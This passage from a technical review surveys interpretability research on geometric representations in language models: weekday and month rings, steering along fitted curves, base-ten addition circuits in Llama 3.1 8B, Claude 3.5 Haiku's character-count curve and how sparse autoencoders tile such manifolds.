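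Their explanation is that the time of year influences many words. In a simplified model where these words spread evenly over the year, the eigenvalues of the seasonal harmonics grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so editing the 144 month-to-month entries has little effect on the leading components. The embedding also has too few dimensions to reproduce every edited entry, so it keeps only the broad patterns in the matrix.

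This is strong evidence about the source of rings in word embeddings. The evidence for language models is less direct, because Karkada and colleagues compared Gemma's activations with the theory but did not train a language model on edited text.

### How compression keeps or removes a ring

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that the same statistics do not always lead to a ring. They trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The network multiplied the list by a matrix W to get a much shorter vector, then estimated the original list as

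ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is one word's vector. With 1,000 dimensions, the columns for the months formed a ring, and PCA applied directly to the word lists gave the same ring. Weekdays formed one when Prieto and colleagues repeated the experiment on general web text.

Here, overlap between word vectors was often useful, although the usual account of superposition treats it as a source of error. The vector for "Christmas" pointed towards "December", so seeing "December" in a passage helped the network rebuild "Christmas". When a passage named all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

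The ring disappeared when the network had enough dimensions. In a simplified version with twelve artificial months, the network arranged them in a circle if it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the errors. With twelve, each month had its own perpendicular direction. The months in the Wikipedia network also became nearly perpendicular as its dimensions increased, but the Roman numerals kept their ordered structure up to a higher number of dimensions.

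This differs from the word2vec theory, in which even a very wide embedding keeps the ring because training directly matches vectors to co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues' network is trained only to reconstruct its input, so once it can store each month separately, nothing in its training keeps related months close. Language models are trained differently from both, and we can't infer from either result whether wider language models will keep their rings.

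### Chords and stars

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, prove a more general version of the result for months. It covers any finite group of symmetries, meaning a set of rearrangements that can be combined and reversed. If the rearrangements leave the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words unchanged, and for any two words exactly one rearrangement takes the first to the second, the group determines the possible coordinates of the embedding. The text determines only how large each set of coordinates is. For months, the rearrangements are shifts around the calendar, and the coordinates are the harmonics derived above.

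Real text follows the symmetry only approximately. In a 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, the interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The positions of the months in the four leading components matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after the researchers shuffled the month labels.

Storan and colleagues also analysed the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Shifting every chord up by the same amount, or inverting the chords so that major and minor swap, should leave the statistics roughly unchanged. This symmetry explained 82% of the variation in co-occurrence, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, and the leading pair of components showed them in the order musicians call the circle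 of fifths.

The third example is a sphere. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the night sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory gives spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. The simplest harmonics form the sphere itself, and more complicated ones should follow. Storan and colleagues found them in that order in five of seven language models. A full sphere would give a long H2 bar and no long H1 bar, so a search for loops alone would miss it.

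Storan and colleagues found a weaker version of the sphere in embeddings from four astronomy books. The average cosine similarity with true sky positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 in the language model Mistral Large 2. However, they had chosen the four books from a set of 24 because the books' co-occurrence statistics matched the sky, so the result is less independent. They also note that many families of words have no such symmetry, and that their theorems cover word embeddings, not language model activations.

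### Rings that come from text and rings that come from a task

The networks trained on modular addition also form rings, but word statistics cannot explain those rings. Prieto and colleagues trained such a network on data in which each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no number was associated with any other. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it needed their sines and cosines to do the addition. Accuracy was 94% when the researchers kept only those sines and cosines, and 3% when they removed them.

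A ring in a plot could therefore come from the training text or from a task the model has learned. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether neighbours on the ring tend to occur together in the training data. Neighbouring weekdays and months do, so a model could form the ring before any of its computations use it.

GPT-2 fits this description. It has clear rings for weekdays and months, but when Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it answered 8 of 49 correctly, and guessing would get about 7. On similar questions about months, it got 10 of 144 right, and guessing would get about 12. GPT-2 might still use the rings for something else, such as predicting which month a text will mention next. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do much better on these questions, and changing the angle on their rings changes their answers.

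## Whether the weekday ring is continuous and what the model computes with it

A plot of the weekday ring shows only that the shape exists. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the model uses the ring, whether it answers questions by rotating around it, and whether the points between two days mean something. There is good evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the ring. The evidence on rotation comes mainly from Llama 3.1 8B and counts against it. The stretches between days seem to be mostly empty.

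The circular arrangement of the weekdays is no longer in much doubt. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each weekday and looked for the shortest round trip through the seven averages, using all the activation's dimensions rather than a two-dimensional plot. Of the 360 possible round trips, the shortest followed the calendar at every layer from 2 to 28. A barcode could not settle the other claims, because seven isolated states and seven samples of a continuous ring produce the same bars.

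### Changing the day by moving it around the ring

Engels and colleagues tested the models on prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Combining seven starting days with durations of one to seven days gives 49 problems, and the month version has 144. Mistral 7B got 31 weekday problems and 125 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Both had only trivial accuracy on plain modular arithmetic problems such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

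To find the ring in these prompts, Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe, their linear map from activations to a circle, using five principal components of the activations at the weekday token. They also used the probe to edit activations, for example to make "Monday" act like "Thursday". They first replaced the activation with the average over all the prompts, which removes anything specific to Monday. They then shifted that average within the five components until the probe placed it at Thursday's position. The answer should then change from Wednesday to Saturday.

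They ran this edit 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months, and measured how far the model's score for the new answer rose relative to its score for the original answer. In early layers, the edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the target day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

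The ring that Engels and colleagues found by clustering SAE directions also passed this test. At layer 8 of Mistral, editing in the ring's plane changed the difference between the two scores to −2.01 on average, compared with −2.58 for a probe fitted directly to the prompts (lower is better). When they reused both probes at layer 6, the directly fitted one had almost no effect, while the SAE plane gave −2.32. This is encouraging for unsupervised searches, because the model uses a ring that was found without weekday labels.

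Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to 2,100 positions in the plane of the ring, covering 21 radii and 100 angles, and recorded which day Mistral then ranked highest. The top-ranked day depended mainly on the angle, so later layers use the angle to identify the day named in the prompt. They might still use it only to look up one of seven separate days. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it recorded a single day for each position, even when the angle fell between two days.

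### Smooth steering along a fitted curve

Engels and colleagues found that, in ordinary text, the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. They then tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the activation for the early phrase shifted towards Sunday and the one for the late phrase towards Tuesday. This suggests that the ring might represent time continuously, but they only plotted the activations and did not test whether Mistral uses the shift.

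Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues provide stronger evidence for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took the layer-28 activation at the position just before the answer. They averaged these activations by correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They did the same with the model's output probabilities for the seven days and for everything else combined. The outputs also form a loop, because when the model gives nearly all the probability to Friday, it gives most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday.

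For weekdays, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53, respectively.

Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along a path from one day to another. When the path followed the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. When it followed a straight line, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days. They scored each path by the average distance between its outputs and the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays, paths along the curve scored 0.34 and straight paths 0.93.

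They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the ring better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42).

This is a good argument for following the curve when steering, but weaker evidence that the points between days mean anything. Both curves are interpolated from seven averages, so the standard for a normal output between days is itself a guess. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, so a gradual change in the activation will usually produce a gradual change in the probabilities. And the model can split its output probability evenly between Tuesday and Wednesday without representing the midnight between them.

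### A staircase with seven steps

Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, on the weekday token itself. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", after which the seven weekday names together get about 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions. A prompt that calls for a weekday as the answer could force a choice between seven options even if the underlying representation were continuous.

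They fitted the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues and replaced the activation a with

x = a + σ(u) − c

Here c is the average activation for the day in the sentence, and σ(u) is the point a fraction u of the way around the curve. If u corresponds to a day, this is the usual difference-of-averages steering.

Over equal distances around the curve, the output and the late-layer activations barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. The response looked like a staircase with seven steps, which became steeper in later layers. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

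Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast with the arithmetic questions. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced a stepped change, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth one. Both results can be correct because the experiments act on different rings, one for the day named in the question and one for the answer. Steering the named day gave the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering the answer position did not work until layer 18 and reached 83% success by layer 31.

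To map the area around the ring, Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity. A tiny change δ in the layer-2 activation x changes the layer-28 activation y by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ. Their overall measure is the size of this matrix:

‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

If we push x in a random direction, the average squared response is proportional to ‖J‖². Earlier studies found that activations from real text tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers. So if every point on the ring were a natural state for the model, we would expect ‖J‖ to be low all the way round.

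Gupta and colleagues measured J at 56 angles and 17 radii, from the centre out to 1.6 times the ring's radius. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays, and the low regions extended inwards and outwards from each day like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between days than at the days themselves.

| Model | All directions | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | Random direction outside the ring's space |
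|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Movement along the ring clearly has uneven effects in Llama and Mistral. The argument from plateaus is weaker because it depends on sensitivity in all directions. By that measure, Llama's days differ from the gaps by only 12%, and GPT-2 XL has almost no spokes. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. They add that the high sensitivity between days could partly come from how they drew the curve, though this would also be a problem for anyone steering along such a curve.

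The steps might also come from the names of the days, since there are only seven to output. Gupta and colleagues removed all the weekday tokens from the output and measured again. The effect shrank considerably, but seven peaks remained. The pattern was strongest in the scores of tokens unrelated to weekdays, so the weekday names amplify the steps but don't fully explain them.

We would expect the staircase if later layers round a position on the ring to the nearest day. Such rounding would make the weekday ring quite different from the ring attractor models of head-direction cells, in which every position is equally stable.

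### Looking for something between two days

A staircase could appear even if the gaps between days are not empty, because a model could represent the time of day in the gap between Tuesday and Wednesday but not use it when only the day matters. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that would put activations in the gaps. They first varied the time of day in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock times.

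The time of day had its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the ring, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. Within the plane, early times shifted each day towards the previous one and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If a full turn of the ring represented a week, 6.3° would be about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted the days by similar amounts.

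The shift also had no visible effect on the model's predictions. Gupta and colleagues took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday activation up to halfway along the ring toward the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along the main early-to-late direction, which lies outside the ring, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is the study's clearest result because it shows that the model represents the time of day outside the ring.

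Points between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied how strongly each sentence favoured one day. The activations kept pointing at one candidate or the other and moved towards the centre of the ring. Compared with certain sentences, those with an even split had a radius 21 to 27% smaller and an angle no further from the nearest day. If the model had averaged its two candidates, an even split between days two apart would have pointed at the day between them, at 62% of the normal radius.

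This fits the earlier observation that a token's distance from the centre reflects how strongly the weekday feature is active. The evidence is less conclusive for neighbouring days, whose spokes were too close together for the two groups of activations to separate cleanly. Gupta and colleagues also measured activations at the full stop of a statement, so the model could still represent split predictions along the curve at the answer position, where Wurgaft and colleagues saw probability move smoothly between days.

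Finally, Gupta and colleagues tested natural text, using 32,799 excerpts from the web dataset FineWeb, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. At first, there seemed to be activations in the gaps between days, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To find out why, they replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly been shifting the whole ring, rather than rotating it or moving individual days into the gaps.

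This correction requires knowing which words to swap, so a search for unknown concepts could not use it. Without the correction, the scatter would probably make the ring's hole hard to find in a barcode.

The excerpts could also miss one likely source of intermediate points. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Tuesday evening", and these models process text from left to right, so the activation at "Tuesday" cannot reflect "evening". The clock-time sentences avoid this problem by putting the time first, but they are less natural.

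Together, these tests make it unlikely that the weekday ring is a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues do not conclude that the ring is an illusion, and they point out that weekdays are unusually likely to show separate states because there are only seven of them. Their result may not carry over to concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

### Adding in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out phrases like "three days after Friday" by converting the day or month to a number, adding in base ten, and converting the sum back. It was reasonable to expect the model to rotate Friday three steps around the weekday ring instead, because small networks trained on modular addition use circles to add. All twelve members of the team also worked on the steering study by Wurgaft and colleagues, so the two papers do not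 come from competing groups.

The model's mistakes were an early hint about how it computes its answers. If the model worked on a ring, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January, because a ring has no beginning or end. Feucht and colleagues numbered the days from Monday and the months from January, then compared the model's accuracy across different values of the sum before wrapping around.

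| Task | Sum within one cycle | Sum in the second cycle | Sum in the third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

Accuracy was 64.9% across all weekday problems that pass the end of the week. The weekday figures alone are not strong evidence against rotation, because most of the drop comes from the third column, where the model must count forward at least eight days. The drop for months after a single wrap is stronger evidence, although larger numbers might be harder under any method.

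Their interventions are much stronger evidence. They trained a procedure to find a small subspace of the activation that holds one input to the problem, such as the starting day. To test a subspace, they replaced its contents with those from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For example, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

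Replacing the starting day or the number of days succeeded more than 98% of the time when done at the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP of layer 18. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Immediately after this MLP, the two inputs could no longer be replaced cleanly, but the answer could, so the model combines the inputs there. Engels and colleagues had likewise found that MLPs compute the answer in Mistral and Llama 3, while attention only moves the inputs into place.

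If layer 18 worked by rotating around the weekday ring, the ring should be visible at that layer. Feucht and colleagues used the circular probe from Engels and colleagues and found the ring at the weekday token across many layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Engels and colleagues similarly found a clear ring for the answer at layer 25 in Mistral, after subtracting the effects of the starting day and the number of days.

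Feucht and colleagues then moved activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. When they moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the second month, since 14 is two more than 12. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Across the month questions, it gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never gave the name of a month.

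The best evidence against rotation is that this experiment also separated 9 from 21, although both lead to September. They would be the same point on a ring of twelve months, so layer 18 must hold something other than a position on that ring.

The circles Llama uses at this stage represent numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition to read the sum's position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The position on the period-10 circle, for example, gives the sum's last digit. Using the same probes to change the sum also changed the model's answers about weekdays, months and hours, but the intervention had to be ten times the normal size and failed on some prompts.

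They traced most of the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Setting these 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on the 49 basic weekday problems from 92% to 41%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 90%.

The explanation fits weekdays least well. January behaves like 1, as expected, but the experiments with ordinary sums worked only if Monday was treated as 5, while changing the sum with probes worked best if Saturday was treated as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days, but they are still confident that the 28 neurons do the adding, because switching them off makes weekday answers worse too.

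None of this conflicts with the finding that models use the ring. When Engels and colleagues moved Monday to Thursday's position, they changed the day that went into the calculation. A model that converts this position to a number before adding would respond the same way as one that rotates it around the ring. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ring seems to store the day at the start and the answer at the end, while the addition in between uses other circles.

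Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards, so Mistral may work differently. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers in the tests by Engels and colleagues, 13 were one day too early. Either a rotation that stopped short or a sum that was one too small would cause this. Llama 3 8B made a different kind of mistake, answering Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 errors.

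Feucht and colleagues also left open how Llama turns 14 into February. That step seems to cause many of Llama's mistakes. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", moving the model's internal result into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

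## The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Unlike the days of the week, many quantities run from low to high without wrapping around. When Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku processes text with a fixed line width, its activations track the number of characters since the last line break. The activations for successive counts lie along a winding curve with two ends, so there is no hole to detect with persistent homology. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) instead found the curve using a trained dictionary of directions.

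### Knowing when to break a line

Lines in emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues give an example with lines of up to 50 characters. The current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the correct next token is a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it would bring the line to only 46.

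The model receives only tokens, which don't directly show their length in characters. To determine whether the next word fits on the line, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the word's length.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

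### A curve in six dimensions

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a curve that spans several dimensions, even though a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and needed six principal components to cover 95% of the variance between the averages. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the next three.

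Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the count in a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Of its 10 million directions, ten respond to the character count, each over its own range. On the word "called" in the aluminum example, two of them were active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and become wider at higher counts. They compare these directions to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is on one stretch of a track. Rebuilding the activations from the ten directions alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks.

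To test whether Haiku uses the six-dimensional subspace, they set it to zero in one early layer. This made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the aluminum example by replacing an activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average activation at the true count of 42 and μ_c is the average at some other count c. They made this change at the last word and a matching one at the word before it, in three early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. Haiku therefore uses this subspace, although the test doesn't show that it needs the curve's particular shape.

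The curve winds for much the same reason that the ring of months has higher harmonics. Suppose we want each count to have a vector similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with 150 dimensions, but with only a few, the best approximation keeps just the leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix. Counts a moderate distance apart then become negatively similar, and counts further apart become positively similar again. Haiku's averages have this pattern, and sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of their variance than the same number of principal components.

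### Turning one curve against another

Line-break tokens have a second curve, which encodes the width of the line that just ended. Haiku compares the two curves using attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. An attention head applies one linear map to the current token's activation and another to each earlier token's activation. The dot product of the two results determines how much information the head takes from that earlier token.

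In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these maps turn the count curve relative to the width curve, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A single harmonic is enough to see why this works. If count i has the angle ωi, width k has the angle ωk, and the head turns the count by ωε, the dot product is

cos(ω(i + ε − k))

The dot product is largest when k − i = ε, so the head responds most strongly when ε characters remain. If both quantities lay on straight lines through the origin, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

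One head cannot measure the remaining space precisely. The first boundary head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which produces a new curve for the number of characters remaining. Two principal components explain 92% of its variance. Replacing the activation in this smaller subspace also changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

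The final decision is linear. About 90% of the way through the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and are only moderately curved. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. Applied to real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from cases where Haiku predicts a different next word from the one in the text.

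Gurnee and colleagues used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the disruptive ones were related to code or delimiters.

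### Comparing numbers along straight lines

Other comparisons do not need a curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. Its activations for the numbers were curved, but changing them along a single direction was often enough to change its answer. The model represents each of the two numbers along its own direction and adds the results, which places every pair of numbers on a plane. Twelve neurons in two layers then do most of the comparing.

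The methods may differ because the tasks require different information. Choosing the larger number requires only the sign of the difference, while breaking a line requires the size of the difference to within a few characters.

A single curved representation can also serve two purposes. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small attention model to output the largest number so far in a sequence. One direction ordered the numbers and accounted for 70% of the variance between them. The remaining dimensions were curved and identified the number. Replacing only the component along the ordering direction changed the model's choice of number at 40% of the positions where it should have, and changed the number's identity at under 1%. Replacing the rest changed the identity at 92% and the choice at under 3%.

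A linear probe on this small model predicted the number with an R² of 0.981, almost as high as the probe on Haiku. But the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction that controlled the comparison, so a very accurate probe can miss the direction a model uses.

### The curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the character count in models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters.

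| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3 to 19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The stronger models had smooth curves with the counts in order, while GPT-2's was less regular. Model size does not explain the difference, since Pythia-410m predicted line breaks far better than the much larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more, including how much fixed-width text it contains.

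The curves seem simpler than Haiku's, with most of the variance in three components instead of six, but T-Tech used only one line width. SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B also had directions that respond to a limited range of counts. This is good evidence that the curve is common, but weaker evidence about the rest of Haiku's mechanism, because T-Tech did not change the activations or look for boundary heads.

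### Why a barcode says little about an open curve

The barcode of an open curve should have one H0 bar that outlasts the others and no long H1 or H2 bars. A straight line, a filled disc, a solid ball and a shapeless blob all have the same barcode, so persistent homology cannot distinguish a precise character count from an unordered cloud. Without a long H1 bar, it also provides no circular coordinate for recovering each token's count.

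Distances along a nearest-neighbour graph can recover the order of points on an open curve, as they did for GPT-2's representations of years, but only after someone has isolated the relevant activations.

A winding curve can also produce a false loop. If the turns of a helix are close together, the Vietoris–Rips complex joins neighbouring turns before it fills the space inside them. The helix then looks like a hollow tube, which has a long H1 bar. Gurnee and colleagues simulated points on a six-dimensional sphere that attracted their neighbours along a curve and repelled all the others. As they added points and narrowed the range of attraction, the curve wound more tightly, approaching a space-filling curve. Tighter winding brings distant parts of the curve close to each other more often.

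The open models come close to producing a false loop in a simpler way. T-Tech estimated that the character-count curve for Llama 3.1 8B, in the first two principal components, would take 154.7 characters to complete a full turn, slightly more than the 150-character line. The curve covers about 96% of a circle by this estimate, though the average angle between successive counts suggests about 80%.

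If the curve had a constant radius of one, its ends would be about 0.23 apart by the first estimate and 1.16 by the second. The complex would join the ends at that scale and create a loop that lasts until about 1.73. The ratio of death to birth would be about 7.5 in the first case, which would look like a convincing ring, and about 1.5 in the second.

The time-shifted controls from the neuroscience studies probably wouldn't catch this mistake. They break up the open curve along with any loop, so the false bar would still be longer than the bars in the shifted data. More principal components might separate the ends. Checking the character counts in order around the supposed loop would also expose the mistake, because the count would jump from about 150 to 1.

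### How sparse autoencoders tile curves and rings

Each of Haiku's ten count directions covers one stretch of the curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) calls this tiling and examines how it affects large dictionaries. The researchers trained SAEs on points from a circle of radius one. As they added directions, each direction covered a smaller arc and the training loss kept falling slightly, up to dozens of directions.

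This could waste much of a dictionary. Suppose feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and the SAE gives it nᵢ of its N directions. The total loss is

Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where L(n) is the loss on one feature that has n directions. Michaud and colleagues assume that pᵢ falls as i^−(1+α) and that L(n) falls as n^−β. A large α means that most features are much rarer than the commonest ones. A small β means that extra directions for the same feature keep helping, but only slowly.

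In the best allocation, adding a direction to any feature reduces the loss by the same amount, so nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). If α is smaller than β, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because common manifolds take up most of the new directions. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features because a single common manifold took up so many of the directions.

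Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. Their best evidence against it is that SAEs trained on shapes with varying radius used only about two directions per dimension, one pointing each way, and gained little from having more. The radius of the weekday ring varies too. Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges.

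The direct estimates are less helpful. Michaud and colleagues suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often the directions fire in two of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. They measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, but by their own formula the slope should be −(1+α), which would make α negative, the harmless case. The firing rates also may not match the frequencies of the underlying features.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines an SAE as capturing a manifold if a small, fixed group of directions can rebuild every point on it. For a flat ring around the origin, this might be four directions, two for each axis. Tiling can fall short of this in two ways. In shattering, each part of the manifold has its own directions, with almost no overlap. In dilution, many overlapping directions are active at each point, and no small group covers the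 whole shape.

SAEs were first tested on artificial data made by adding together a few points from 48 known shapes, including circles, tori and spheres. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four directions were active at once. Allowing fewer broke the shapes into fragments, and allowing many more diluted them.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They rebuilt manifolds for concepts such as weekdays, colours and temperature by adding SAE directions one at a time. The reconstructions kept improving even when there were many more directions than the manifold had dimensions, so the SAEs were diluting the manifolds instead of capturing them. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some directions that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who looked only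 at a last-digit direction would have little reason to suspect that it was part of a timeline.

Recovering the whole shape requires grouping the directions. Engels and colleagues grouped directions that point in similar ways, but directions that cover different parts of a curve may be nearly perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which directions are active together. They recorded each direction i as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 otherwise, and fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

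p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if directions i and j tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Either sign can indicate a shared manifold, because directions that capture a shape are active together, while those that shatter it are active at different times.

In a very small test, with three directions each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the Ising model separated the three groups clearly, while similarity between directions did not. A simpler measure of how often directions are active together also worked well. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping as a workaround until there are tools built for curved shapes. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) proposes one such tool, which uses polynomials to describe shapes that single directions cannot.

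### Curved beliefs about random numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, also found curves that don't form loops. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. Its activations traced one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and another, roughly perpendicular to the first, as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200.

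Linear probes identified which of nine means a list had, with accuracy rising from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from 350 worked only on nearby means and got worse further along the curve. The mean is therefore easy to read with many local probes, though none of their directions works over the whole range.

Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500. Adding part of the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 raised the mean of the model's predictions but also spread them out much more. Following the curve raised the mean and kept the spread close to its original value. Ordinary lists can have a mean of 500, so real activations determine the middle of this curve. This makes the case for following the curve stronger than for weekdays, where few real activations seem to fall between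 the days.

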